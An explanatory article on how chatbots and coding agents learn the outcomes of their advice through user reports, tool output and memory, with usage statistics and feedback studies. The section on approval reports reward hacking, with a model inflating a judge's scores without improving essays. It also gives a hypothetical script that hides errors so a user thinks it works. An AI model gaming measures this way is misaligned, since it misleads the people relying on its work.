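# How Advice-Only Chatbots Learn the Results of Their Advice

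## What a chatbot can and cannot observe

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in writing. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and then produce replies to the text they receive. People ask chatbots for recipes, contract clauses, medical opinions and computer code, and then act on the answers. A chatbot that only gives advice does not cook the meal or run the code, so it can take the outcome into account only if the result later reaches it as text or an image.

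A chatbot often learns the results of its advice, mostly because people report them. In a human-mediated loop, the chatbot advises, a person acts, and the person reports the result. In direct actuation, the AI system acts through software tools or machines and receives the results without a person in between. The same model can work either way, depending on the software around it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's programming agent, Claude edits files and runs commands when it has tools, but "can only respond with text" without them.

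### Between messages

A language model works in separate calls. In each call, it reads a context, which is all the text and images it can use for that reply, and writes the reply. The computation then stops, so nothing runs while the user acts on the advice. If the user doesn't write back, the model gets no signal from that silence, because there is no call in which it could receive one.

The software around a chatbot makes separate requests to the model look like one continuous conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who send requests to Claude from their own programs, calls the interface stateless, which means that each request normally has to contain the whole conversation so far. OpenAI's *Conversation state* uses the same word. When the user sends a third message, the model receives the first two messages, its replies to them and the new message as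 a single input. Its next reply is then included in the following input.

The earlier replies may not be genuine. Anthropic tells programmers that they can write synthetic replies and put them in the history where Claude's would go, so the model's only evidence that it gave some piece of advice is that the transcript contains it. Anthropic is also testing message threads, in which its servers keep the conversation and the programmer sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after the last request. Threads save programmers from resending the history, but the model still does nothing between requests.

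A call can start without anyone typing, however. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user can have ChatGPT run on a timer, up to once an hour on paid plans, or in response to an event such as a new email, up to 30 times an hour. Some of these tasks monitor a web page or an account for changes. Each run is still a call like any other, and the user must have set the task to check the right source beforehand.

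None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. For a chatbot in use, learning a result means that the result enters the context. Training can provide a second, slower feedback loop. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* mentions that OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on. This does not affect the conversation in which the user got the advice. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes cutting this slower loop by training a predictor without any signal from the effects of its own deployed answers.

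### Open and closed loops

Control engineers distinguish between open and closed loops. A boiler on a timer that heats the house from six to eight every morning, however warm the rooms already are, runs in an open loop because the temperature has no influence on the boiler. Replacing the timer with a thermostat closes the loop, because the thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the boiler on or off and measures again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the online companion to a textbook on feedback, defines a closed loop as systems connected in a cycle, so that each influences the other, and an open loop as what remains when something breaks the cycle. The basic closed loop involves sensing, computation and actuation.

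An advice-only chatbot does the computation, while a person carries out the actions and usually does the sensing too. Such a chatbot is like a thermostat with no thermometer and no wire to the boiler. A tenant reads a thermometer in the hall, types in the temperature, sees "boiler on" on the display and walks down to the basement to flip the switch. This works as a closed loop as long as the tenant keeps doing it, but the loop is open whenever the tenant goes out. It also works less well than an ordinary thermostat's loop because the tenant may enter the temperature an hour late, enter it only when the house is cold, or type "freezing" when the thermometer reads 16 degrees.

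The first of these failings is delay, the time between a piece of advice and the moment its result enters the model's context. Delay consists of the time the person takes to act, the time the action takes to produce a result, and the time the person takes to report it. A system that can act directly can remove most of the first and third, but it can do much less about the second, such as the week tomato seeds take to sprout.

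Coverage is the share of outcomes that people report. Low coverage limits what can be learned, and coverage that differs between successes and failures can also mislead. Suppose that 100 people run a script a chatbot wrote for them, and it fails for 20. Fifteen of those 20 return with the error, while only 5 of the 80 for whom it worked return to say thanks. Coverage is 20%, and three quarters of the reports are of failures, although the script works 80% of the time. No single conversation contains all 100 outcomes, but anyone who tallied the reports across conversations would overestimate how often the script fails.

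Fidelity is how closely the user's report matches what happened. An error message copied in full has high fidelity, and "it broke" has very little. Machines have this problem too. FBSwiki lists sensor noise as a drawback of using feedback, because feedback carries the noise into the rest of the system.

### The safety claim

These three quantities matter for an argument about AI safety, which is that an AI system whose only output is text for people to read lacks fast feedback from the world, and so cannot steer events as a system that acts directly can. Steering requires acting, seeing what happened, adjusting and acting again. If every cycle has to pass through a person who may take a day over it, forget to report or garble the report, a plan that needs fifty corrections will probably not get them. The person can also refuse at any point. Text can still have effects under this argument,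 just as the boiler on a timer heats the house without feedback. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, started from the problem that an AI confined to answering questions still affects the world through its answers. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, also found that the language models of their day lacked fast feedback.

### How results get back in

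Whether the loop is missing depends on what counts as a sensor. In a comment on *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an essay on the AI safety research forum Alignment Forum, Tschantz pointed out that the loop is in a sense already closed, because the context is the model's sensory interface and its environment is whatever else writes to the context, such as a human user. This view is useful because it replaces the vague question of what a chatbot "sees" with the concrete question of what writes to its context.

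The most obvious way for a chatbot to learn the result of its advice is for the user to report it, by pasting the text of an error, sending a photo of the collapsed cake or sharing the doctor's letter. Programmers do this often enough that Anthropic (2025) gave it its own category, which covered about a fifth of coding conversations on its chat site.

Users also reveal results without setting out to report them, just by continuing the conversation. A user who asks for step four has probably completed step three. If a user asks how to undo a mass renaming of files, the renaming probably went wrong. The model has to infer these results, and it can be wrong, since the user may have skipped step three.

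Persistent memory is a product feature that stores information from one conversation and adds it to the context of later ones. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory can use sources including past chats, saved memories and files, but does not retain every detail. Memory of past chats can make a result available in later conversations, but someone must first bring that result into a chat.

The last route, through web retrieval or connected accounts, can work without a report from the user. In web retrieval, the system runs a search during a conversation and adds what it finds to the context. A connected account is a data source, such as email, a calendar or health records, that the user has allowed the chatbot to read. If a chatbot with access to the user's email drafts a complaint to a landlord, it can read the landlord's emailed reply. Usually the chatbot checks only after the user returns and asks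 something, but a scheduled task lets it check without being asked.

### One script, two loops

A small job shows where the result of a chatbot's advice can get lost. A user has a folder of 340 photos and asks a chatbot for a Python script that renames each photo with the date and time it was taken.

1. The model writes the script and the user saves it. The delay starts here. The user may run the script at once or leave it until Sunday (*delayed*), and may first change a line, so that the result will belong to a slightly different script from the one in the context (*altered*).
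2. The script runs for ten seconds, renames 212 photos and stops at the next one, an old scan with no date in it. A dozen lines of error text appear, ending in `KeyError: 'EXIF DateTimeOriginal'`. All of this is on the user's screen and none of it is in the context.
3. The user decides what to do about it. If the user searches the web for the error, asks a colleague or gives up, the chatbot gets nothing (*dropped*). If dinner is ready, the error waits (*delayed*).
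4. The user returns to the chat and pastes in the error, perhaps all of it, perhaps only the last line, or just writes "it crashed" (*altered*). The user may well not mention that 212 files already have new names, since the error text does not mention it either (*dropped*).
5. The user presses enter, and the software sends the model the whole history with the error at the end. Here the delay ends. The model writes a new version that skips photos with no date.
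6. The user runs the new version, sees it finish without complaint and closes the laptop. This is an outcome too, and the chatbot never receives it (*dropped*).

The last step caused a worse problem by destroying five photos. The new names give the time only to the second, so six shots taken within one second of a burst got the same name. On a Mac, Python's basic rename function replaces an existing file without warning, so each shot after the first overwrote the one before it. The user may find out months later, when looking for one of the lost photos, and may never connect the loss with the script.

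Suppose the user gives the same job to a coding agent with access to the folder. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. After each tool call, the software around the model runs the command, appends the output to the context and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. In this example, the model writes the script and requests a run, and about ten seconds later the exact error text is in its context. It then writes the fix, requests a second run and receives that output too, all before it replies to the user. The user no longer has to make the decisions in steps 3 and 4, and the model receives evidence of the success in step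 6 without the user having to report it.

An agent can also miss results. Once a session passes a certain length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, so a result can enter the context and later lose its detail. The agent can also miss the five lost photos as easily as the user can. The rename function prints nothing when it overwrites a file, so an agent that reads only the script's output sees no sign of the loss. Counting the files before and after the run would reveal it, because the total falls from 340 to 335. Direct actuation makes that check very easy, but the model still has to initiate it, and if it does so only after the run, the count comes too late to prevent the loss.

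The agent's loop also includes people. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before it edits a file or runs a shell command. A slow user can delay every step, but once the user approves a command, its output goes straight into the context without the user having to relay it. When the agent finishes, it returns the work, and the next prompt is up to the user. If the user would rather have had the photos sorted by place, no command's output will show that, so the agent, like the chatbot, has to wait for the user to say so.

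## Errors and results that users bring back within a conversation

A user who runs into trouble with a chatbot's advice can report it in the same chat. This is the most direct way for the chatbot to learn a result, since the advice is still in the context and the product needs no memory or search feature. Most research on these reports concerns programming, partly because large collections of coding conversations are public and partly because computers generate many of the reports.

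### What users send

When a program crashes, the computer usually prints an error message and a stack trace, which is a list of the function calls in progress, with file names and line numbers. The user can paste both into the chat without understanding them. In *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2025) studied 686 ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked in discussions of software problems on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The developers often pasted code and errors without marking where their own words ended, so the researchers used GPT-4 to find the pasted parts and then checked the whole dataset by hand.

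In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for programming by telling a model what you want and barely reading the code. In the same post, he wrote that he pasted in error messages with no comment, and that this usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. Pasting an error without comment can work because the model's context already contains the code, so the error text is often the only other information the model needs.

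Outside programming, users more often have to put the result into words. How well "the dough didn't rise" describes what happened depends on what the baker noticed and thought worth typing. A baker who doesn't know that water temperature matters won't mention that the water was nearly boiling. The model can ask about it, but that takes another message and another wait.

Most current chatbots also accept images. The software cuts an image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes along with the words of the conversation. A photo of the loaf can show details the baker wouldn't have mentioned, such as a tin too large for the dough, but it can't show what happened an hour earlier. For computer errors, a screenshot is usually less useful than copied text, because it leaves out any text outside the window, and small print can become illegible if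 the software shrinks the image.

Live video shortens the delay further. OpenAI added camera and screen sharing to ChatGPT's voice mode in December 2024, and Google added them to its Gemini app in 2025. While the user talks, the software passes frames from the camera or screen into the context. Someone adjusting a bicycle brake can point the phone at it, ask whether the pads line up with the rim, and hear the answer while still working, without having to describe what they see. For visible, quick results, this comes close to giving the chatbot a sensor, though it still can't make the adjustment itself and can miss anything that happens between frames or out of shot.

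### How a report changes the next reply

Since the weights are fixed, a user's report can affect the model's reply only through the context. The model draws its reply *r* from a probability distribution *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*r* | *c*), where *c* is the context and θ stands for the weights. When the photo-renaming script crashed on an old scan, the context grew from the user's request, *c*₁, to *c*₂ = (*c*₁, *r*₁, *u*), where *r*₁ is the script and *u* is the message containing the error. The model then draws the second script from *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*r* | *c*₂). The new context makes a script that crashes on undated photos much less likely and a script that skips them much more likely.

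Training would instead change the model's parameters θ, and so its replies to everyone. What a user reports in a conversation affects only that conversation, so if another user asks for the same script an hour later, the model may well write the same bug again.

Researchers call this kind of adaptation in-context learning. The term became widely known through GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists three old file names, each next to the new name the user wants, and then a fourth old name alone, a capable model completes the fourth pair by the same rule, although nobody stated the rule and no training took place.

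Learning from a failure is harder than learning from examples like these, because the model sees only a wrong answer and has to work out the right one. It does this by combining the user's report with what it learned in training. It knows from training that a `KeyError` means a missing entry, that scans often have no date, and that programmers usually test for an entry before using it, but only the report in its context shows that the error happened on this user's computer.

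How much a user needs to report depends on the problem. Three words of a common error message may identify a problem that thousands of programmers have discussed online. But a description of a sick houseplant that short fits a dozen causes, and the model can't narrow them down unless the user adds something.

### How often people report back

In its April 2025 study, Anthropic measured how often people do this with Claude. It took 500,000 coding interactions from one week and had Claude sort them by how the person and the model shared the work. In the pattern it named "feedback loop", Claude completes the task while a person helps validate it, for example by sending any errors back. This pattern made up 21.3% of coding interactions on Claude.ai, the chat site, and 35.8% on Claude Code, the programming agent.

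The category covers more than pasted errors, which may explain why the figure is higher for the agent even though Claude Code runs programs itself and receives their errors directly. One definition in the study is task completion guided by "environmental feedback", which could include errors from the agent's own tools. Anthropic's January 2026 definition is that users automate tasks and give feedback as needed. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) gave the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That user is stating a preference about a draft that nobody has sent yet, so there is no result to report.

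People who work with an agent also have plenty to correct besides crashes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it, so feedback on what to do has to come from the person.

The category can also miss reported errors. A chat in which a user works through a bug with Claude step by step may be classified as "task iteration", which Anthropic defines as collaborative refinement. So 21.3% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of coding chats that contain a reported error. The figure better supports Anthropic's comparison within Claude.ai, where feedback loops were 18.3 percentage points more common in software work than in other work. That would put the share in other work at only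 about 3%. A compiler rejects bad code within seconds and produces an error message that the user can copy, whereas advice about back pain produces no such message.

More recent figures cover all subjects together. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people automated a task, and the share that were "directive", meaning that the user handed over a task with minimal back-and-forth. Automated conversations are either directive or feedback loops, so subtracting the directive share from the automated share gives the feedback-loop share, to within about a percentage point.

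| All Claude.ai conversations | Automation | Directive | Feedback loop, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 27% | about 14% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 39% | about 10% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 32% | about 13% |

The latest figure that can be calculated from Anthropic's published totals is about 13%, for November. Only about a third of these conversations concerned computing, so the drop from the coding study's 21.3% doesn't mean that feedback loops became rarer. The rise since August may not mean much either, because Anthropic changed the model that sorts the conversations after the August sample. It had previously found that such a change affects the results, though usually modestly.

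In a newer sample, from February 2026, feedback loops made up 438 of 4,704 conversations (9.3%) in the United Arab Emirates. The sample is in the public data repository for Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* For the same month, Anthropic (2026) reported that coding was moving from the chat site to its programming interface, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic. If that continues, people will paste fewer errors into chats, but the model may receive more errors overall because Claude Code collects them itself.

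Anthropic's categories describe whole conversations and don't show how many users never came back, but public logs can help with that. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025; current version August 2026) introduces CodeChat, a dataset drawn from WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations with ChatGPT models between April 2023 and July 2025. CodeChat includes the 587,568 conversations in which at least one reply contained a code block labeled with its programming language.

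In 81% of these conversations, the user sent one message, received one reply and never wrote again. The other 19% had at least two exchanges, an exchange being one user message and the reply to it, and 3% had ten or more. This puts a ceiling on coverage within the conversation. In at least four out of five cases where ChatGPT wrote code for someone, no result came back in that chat. Some users may have opened a new chat to paste the error, which this count would miss, and many presumably had no problem to report. (The next section deals with failures that users never mention.)

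Users can bring back results only in conversations with more than one exchange, and the share of such conversations depends on who is in the data. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined an earlier version of WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 models. It used a model to split each conversation by topic and kept the parts about programming. Of the resulting 66,371 conversations, 19,507, or 29%, had more than one exchange. WildChat's users came to a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, and may behave differently from people who pay for a chatbot and use it all day.

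Even when users write back, they are often asking for something else. Zhong and colleagues read 383 conversations about AI tools for business, the topic with the most exchanges, and labelled the reason for each follow-up message. Among runs of three consecutive follow-ups, the most common pattern was three switches to a different problem, at 16.0%. Three complaints about a wrong reply made up 1.9%. The true coverage of results in CodeChat is therefore probably well below 19%, though nobody has counted it directly.

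### Whether the report helps

A chatbot often improves its answer when a user complains, but it might have done the same if simply asked to check its work. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) separated the two effects by planting errors in good answers.

They started with 500 difficult questions, mostly about software and mathematics, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. A second model then wrote four versions of each answer, each with a small change that left it fluent but wrong. In the first, it swapped cause and effect. In the second, it deleted a vital detail, for example by turning a command that deletes inactive users' accounts into one that deletes everyone's. In the third, it replaced names with similar but incorrect ones, and in the fourth, it reversed logical conditions. This produced 2,000 damaged answers.

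The same model wrote three messages of the kind a user might send about each error. One explained how to fix it, one only described the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong. The researchers then asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, to improve the damaged answers, giving them either one of these messages or no feedback. A stronger Gemini model judged whether each revision had fixed the planted error.

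| What the model received | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A statement that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| An explanation of the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The two middle rows come from smaller samples of 400 answers each, and the paper's main text gives lower figures for Qwen, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the full explanation.)

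The larger model found most of the errors unaided, so the title overstates the case. Still, the full explanation cut that model's failures by about two thirds, from 13.7% to 4.4%. In the table, each step from "it's wrong" towards a precise account of the error brought more fixes, and the smaller model gained far more from precision than the larger one did.

Real users are less precise than these synthetic ones, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. They first removed complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, which ruled out about half of the feedback. Gemini's success rate rose from 70% without feedback to 89% with it, and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These results are less reliable because the judge could only check whether a revision addressed the user's complaint, which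 is easier than solving the problem. The judge also agreed with human annotators only slightly more than chance, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

This design may understate the value of a reported result, because the planted errors are in the text of the answer and a sufficiently careful model could find nearly all of them by rereading. Rereading the photo script, however, would not reveal that the 213th file is a scan without a date. A careful programmer might guess that such files exist and guard against them, but could confirm this one only on the user's computer. Better models will need less help finding errors in their own text, but they will still depend on reports for facts about the user's circumstances.

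Evidence from everyday use fits this, though it is harder to interpret. From its November 2025 data, Anthropic estimated that Claude succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours when requests came through the programming interface. On Claude.ai, the same success rate held for tasks of about 19 hours. The evaluation group METR had put the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two hours on its own fixed set of tasks. Anthropic's explanation is partly that people in a chat can break a big job into steps, creating a feedback loop that lets Claude correct course. But chat users also pick their tasks and may not bring jobs they expect to fail. Claude itself also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so the gap, though large, can't be credited to feedback alone.

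Practice seems to matter as well. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group iterated more and handed over whole tasks less often. Their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or about 3 points more often among people doing the same narrow task. People may learn what to tell the model, or those who did badly may have given up before reaching six months.

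Ehsani and colleagues judged 62% of ChatGPT conversations from GitHub helpful for resolving the software problem under discussion. ChatGPT did better on well-defined problems such as compilation errors, and worse on debugging that needed a deep understanding of the whole project. This is probably due in part to context. A compiler error pasted with the code it refers to contains most of the information needed to fix it, but the evidence of a fault spread across a large system may be in files that nobody thinks to paste. The conversations took place between January 2023 and April 2024, so the 62% figure applies to models that are now several generations old.

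### When the conversation gets long

CodeChat gives mixed evidence on whether code gets steadily better over a conversation, as it should if each report brings the model closer to a working answer. Zhong and colleagues looked for stretches of at least five exchanges in which ChatGPT kept revising the same piece of code. They used a model that recognises similar code to detect when the user had moved on to something else. They then checked each version with standard tools that inspect code without running it and flag problems such as variables that the program uses but never defines.

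In Python, the share of versions with at least one undefined variable rose from 23.5% in the first reply to 32.8% in the fifth. Import errors, where the code refers to a library that the checker can't find, fell from 48.3% to 44.6%. Java code improved, and missing comments fell from 78.1% to 63.4%. In JavaScript and C#, the most common problems showed no significant trend. Syntax errors in C++ rose from 4.2% to 8.1%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

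This doesn't show that feedback made the Python worse. Users whose code worked after two exchanges had no reason to reach a fifth, so the long stretches over-represent difficult jobs. Programs also tend to grow as users ask for more features, and a longer program has more places for an undefined variable. Late in a conversation, ChatGPT may also send only the function it has changed, and a checker that receives only that function will report variables as undefined even if the rest of the user's program defines them. The figures do show that further exchanges don't reliably clean up code, at least with the models in the data, which range from GPT-3.5 to o1. They don't cover agents that run their own code and revise it based on the output.

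Zhong and colleagues also examined how users get syntax errors fixed. They sampled 383 cases in which one reply contained a syntax error and the next contained none, and sorted the user messages that came in between. In 23.0% of cases, the user pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix. In 17.0%, the user asked a question that steered the model towards a solution, and in 16.4%, the user added specific instructions. In 11.0%, the user only asked for the complete code, and in 3.1%, the user moved to a different coding goal.

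This list can't serve as a guide to good prompting, though it is often taken as one, because the sample contains only successes. A type of message could top the list because it works well or just because users send it a lot. Distinguishing the two would require the failures as well. More surprisingly, many errors disappeared although the user's message was mainly about something else. In those cases the model may have corrected the mistake in passing, or replaced the faulty code while doing another job, and the user may never have known about the mistake.

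Zhang and colleagues analysed 378 multi-exchange coding conversations by hand and found a clearer decline in user satisfaction as conversations lengthened and turned increasingly to correcting errors. ChatGPT and the other models also failed to follow instructions more often when fixing bugs or reorganising code than when answering questions. As with CodeChat, cause and effect are hard to separate, because a bug that is hard to fix both lengthens the conversation and makes the user unhappy.

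Controlled tests also point to a weakness in the models themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers gave models a complete instruction in pieces. Once the models went off course, they had persistent trouble staying coherent. The task is the same whether or not the instruction is split, so its difficulty can't explain the trouble.

One likely cause is that failed attempts stay in the conversation history, where they influence each new reply. If the first version rested on a wrong assumption, for instance that every photo has a date, then each later version gives the model another example of code built on it, and in-context learning works on bad examples as well as good ones. The user's reports counteract this, but a pasted error is usually a few lines long, while the failed code may run to hundreds.

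A user can avoid much of this by opening a new chat and pasting in only the current code, the latest error and a full statement of the goal. The new chat loses the misleading history, but it also loses useful results, such as the fact that the obvious fix has already failed, unless the user remembers to include them.

### When approval stands in for the result

Users often judge a reply by reading it rather than by trying it, and ask for changes until they like it. The model still gets feedback, but only about how the answer looks to the user. Repeated revision can then raise the user's opinion of the work without improving it.

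Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, demonstrated reward hacking with two copies of the same model, one acting as author and the other as judge. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while failing at what the measure is supposed to track. The term usually refers to training, where the weights change to fit a flawed reward. In this study the weights stayed fixed, and the model adapted only to what was in its context, as a chatbot does when a user asks for another draft.

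The researchers began with 23 personal essays students had written for college applications. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and wrote suggestions. The author rewrote the essay in response, and the cycle ran five times. People with a background in the humanities also scored every version under the same guidelines. Each version got three human scores, and no one scored two versions from the same chain of drafts, so seeing an essay develop couldn't influence their scores.

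When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores dropped in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. The human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or got worse.

When Pan and colleagues gave the essays to another copy of GPT-3.5 that had no access to the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the gap can't be explained by the model being a poor judge of essays. The gap appeared when the author and the judge had access to the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one had access to more rounds than the other, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. With GPT-4, the judge's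 scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. The researchers suggested that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models from 2023 are too little evidence for a stronger claim.

Newer models can still judge corrections poorly. In the 2026 experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a strong Gemini model compare pairs of revised answers, one written with user feedback and one without. They looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error. With planted errors and the larger of the two revising models, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time, and otherwise preferred the wrong answer or called a tie. With feedback from real conversations, it chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases. Revisions written without feedback changed tone and layout more, and the judge tended to favor those changes.

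A user who keeps asking for new drafts resembles the judge in the essay experiment in some ways. The user has followed the whole conversation and helped shape each version, which makes it hard to see the latest draft as a stranger would. Reading closely is also hard. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the pairs of answers by hand but gave up, because the answers were so long that small details were difficult to track and the topics required too many kinds of expertise. Someone who asked a chatbot for help because they lack expertise is even less able to judge its answers than those annotators were.

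Pan and colleagues suspected that their author and judge drifted together because they were copies of the same model and shared its blind spots. A user at least has different blind spots. For some requests, the user's approval is also the standard. If someone wants an email to sound more casual and is happy with the third draft, then that draft is casual enough. The only thing the model can still miss is how the recipient will react.

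The most important difference is that users can test the advice. The essay judge had only the text, whereas a programmer can run the code and a cook can taste the sauce. Approval after such a test carries information from outside the conversation, and a model can't get it just by writing more persuasively.

Even then, it matters what the user tests. If the person with the photo script pastes in every error and stops when the errors stop, the model could satisfy them with a script that ignores all errors and moves on to the next file. The script would finish without showing an error, the user would write "works now", and any photo that caused trouble would keep its old name. Karpathy's approach of trying random changes until a bug goes away carries the same risk, since a bug can go away because the program no longer does the part of the job that failed. A user who only pastes errors would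 miss this, because they have in effect told the model that the goal is to have no errors. They could catch it by opening the folder and counting the renamed photos.

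## What users leave out or get wrong

Users may never report a result, may leave out the detail that matters, or may report something untrue. The first problem lowers coverage, and the other two lower fidelity.

Suppose someone's home Wi-Fi keeps dropping, and a chatbot advises switching the router to another channel. The user may try this and never write back. They may write "still drops" without adding that it only drops while the microwave is running. Or they may write "that fixed it" when the internet provider had repaired a fault on the line that afternoon. The chatbot can ask about the microwave while the user is still in the conversation. The mistaken report of success is harder to catch because the user believes it and it looks the same as a correct one.

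### Pasted logs and accounts in words

A log, the record a program writes as it runs, can contain details that the user didn't notice, wouldn't remember or can't interpret. A pasted log is therefore less likely than the user's own description to omit or distort what happened. But the chatbot sees the log only if the user comes back and pastes it.

The user also chooses what to paste, and an excerpt can mislead the model even if every line in it is genuine. Suppose a web shop's disk fills up at 2:10. A minute later the database stops accepting orders, and from 2:12 the website logs hundreds of errors about failed checkouts. The owner copies the last thirty lines and asks what is wrong with the checkout page. Those lines contain nothing about the disk, so the model may rewrite checkout code that was working. People can also paste the log of an earlier run by accident, or leave out a warning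 because it looks harmless.

Logs also leave things out, because a program records only what its programmer told it to record. The photo-renaming script printed nothing when it overwrote five photos, so a user who writes "some of my photos are gone" tells the model something that no log of that run shows.

### Failures that users never mention

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models check 100,000 English WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 for failures. The models found a failure in 63% of them. Of these failed conversations, 79% were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. Another 12% were visible, because the user complained, corrected the chatbot or repeated the request. The remaining 9% were mixed, because the user caught some problems and missed others.

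The 79% figure depends heavily on how people used the site. In most of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message. Someone who leaves after one reply can't react to it, so a failure in that reply is invisible almost by definition. In conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible. That is still high, and it is a better measure of how often people who keep talking let a failure pass.

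The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends with the user's goal unresolved and no complaint. This label relies on the user's silence, and it is often unclear from the transcript whether the user gave up or got enough from an incomplete answer. Some users also come back in a new chat, which can reveal a failure that wasn't visible in the first. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user rephrasing or correcting a request from the previous 30 minutes.

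Another weakness is that the annotators were AI models. Three models first tagged each message with signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or frustration from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of the tags, without seeing the conversation, to decide whether there had been a failure and whether it was visible. GPT-5.4 did the same for 10,000 conversations and agreed with Claude 94% of the time. Working from the same summary made agreement more likely, and when the two models judged from the conversations themselves, it fell to 86%. Potts and Sudhof argue that their annotators could detect failures reliably because they were much more capable than the chatbots in the data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That is plausible for a wrong date or broken code, but even a stronger model lacks the facts about a person that it would need to judge whether an answer met their needs.

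To check whether the findings still held, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were invisible. The fall is good news, although Claude Opus 4.6 was again the annotator and so graded its own answers along with the others. The invisibility means little here because no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained about them. The rerun therefore can't show whether people notice newer models' mistakes more or less often.

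None of these figures measures what happened when people followed the advice. The 63% estimates how often a conversation looked flawed to a capable reader. The annotators had only the text, so they could have counted a script as a success if it looked correct but later destroyed five photos. They could also have counted a faulty answer as a failure even if the user fixed it within seconds.

Coverage probably also varies a lot by subject and user. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can test an answer and often know enough to object. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, compares users by their skill with AI in about 27,000 WildChat conversations up to July 2025. Among the most skilled users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least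 skilled.

Part of this gap comes from how skill was rated. A model rated each user's skill from the same conversation and counted passive acceptance of a reply as a sign of low skill, so someone who objected to a bad answer was more likely to get a high rating. The most skilled users had a failure in 64% of their conversations and the least skilled in 24%, perhaps because skilled users bring harder tasks. Multiplying these rates by the share of failures that were visible in each group gives an openly reported failure in about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations and 3% of the least skilled users'. A developer who fixes whatever people complain about would therefore learn much more from each skilled user than from each beginner.

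### What users volunteer

Other researchers have instead counted the feedback that users give without being asked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, all with more than one user message. They removed offensive and non-English conversations, which left 223. About a third of these (77) contained feedback, with 101 cases in total.

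| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the reply, or for confirmation | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and how to correct it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without a correction | 13 |
| Praised the reply or confirmed that it was right | 9 |

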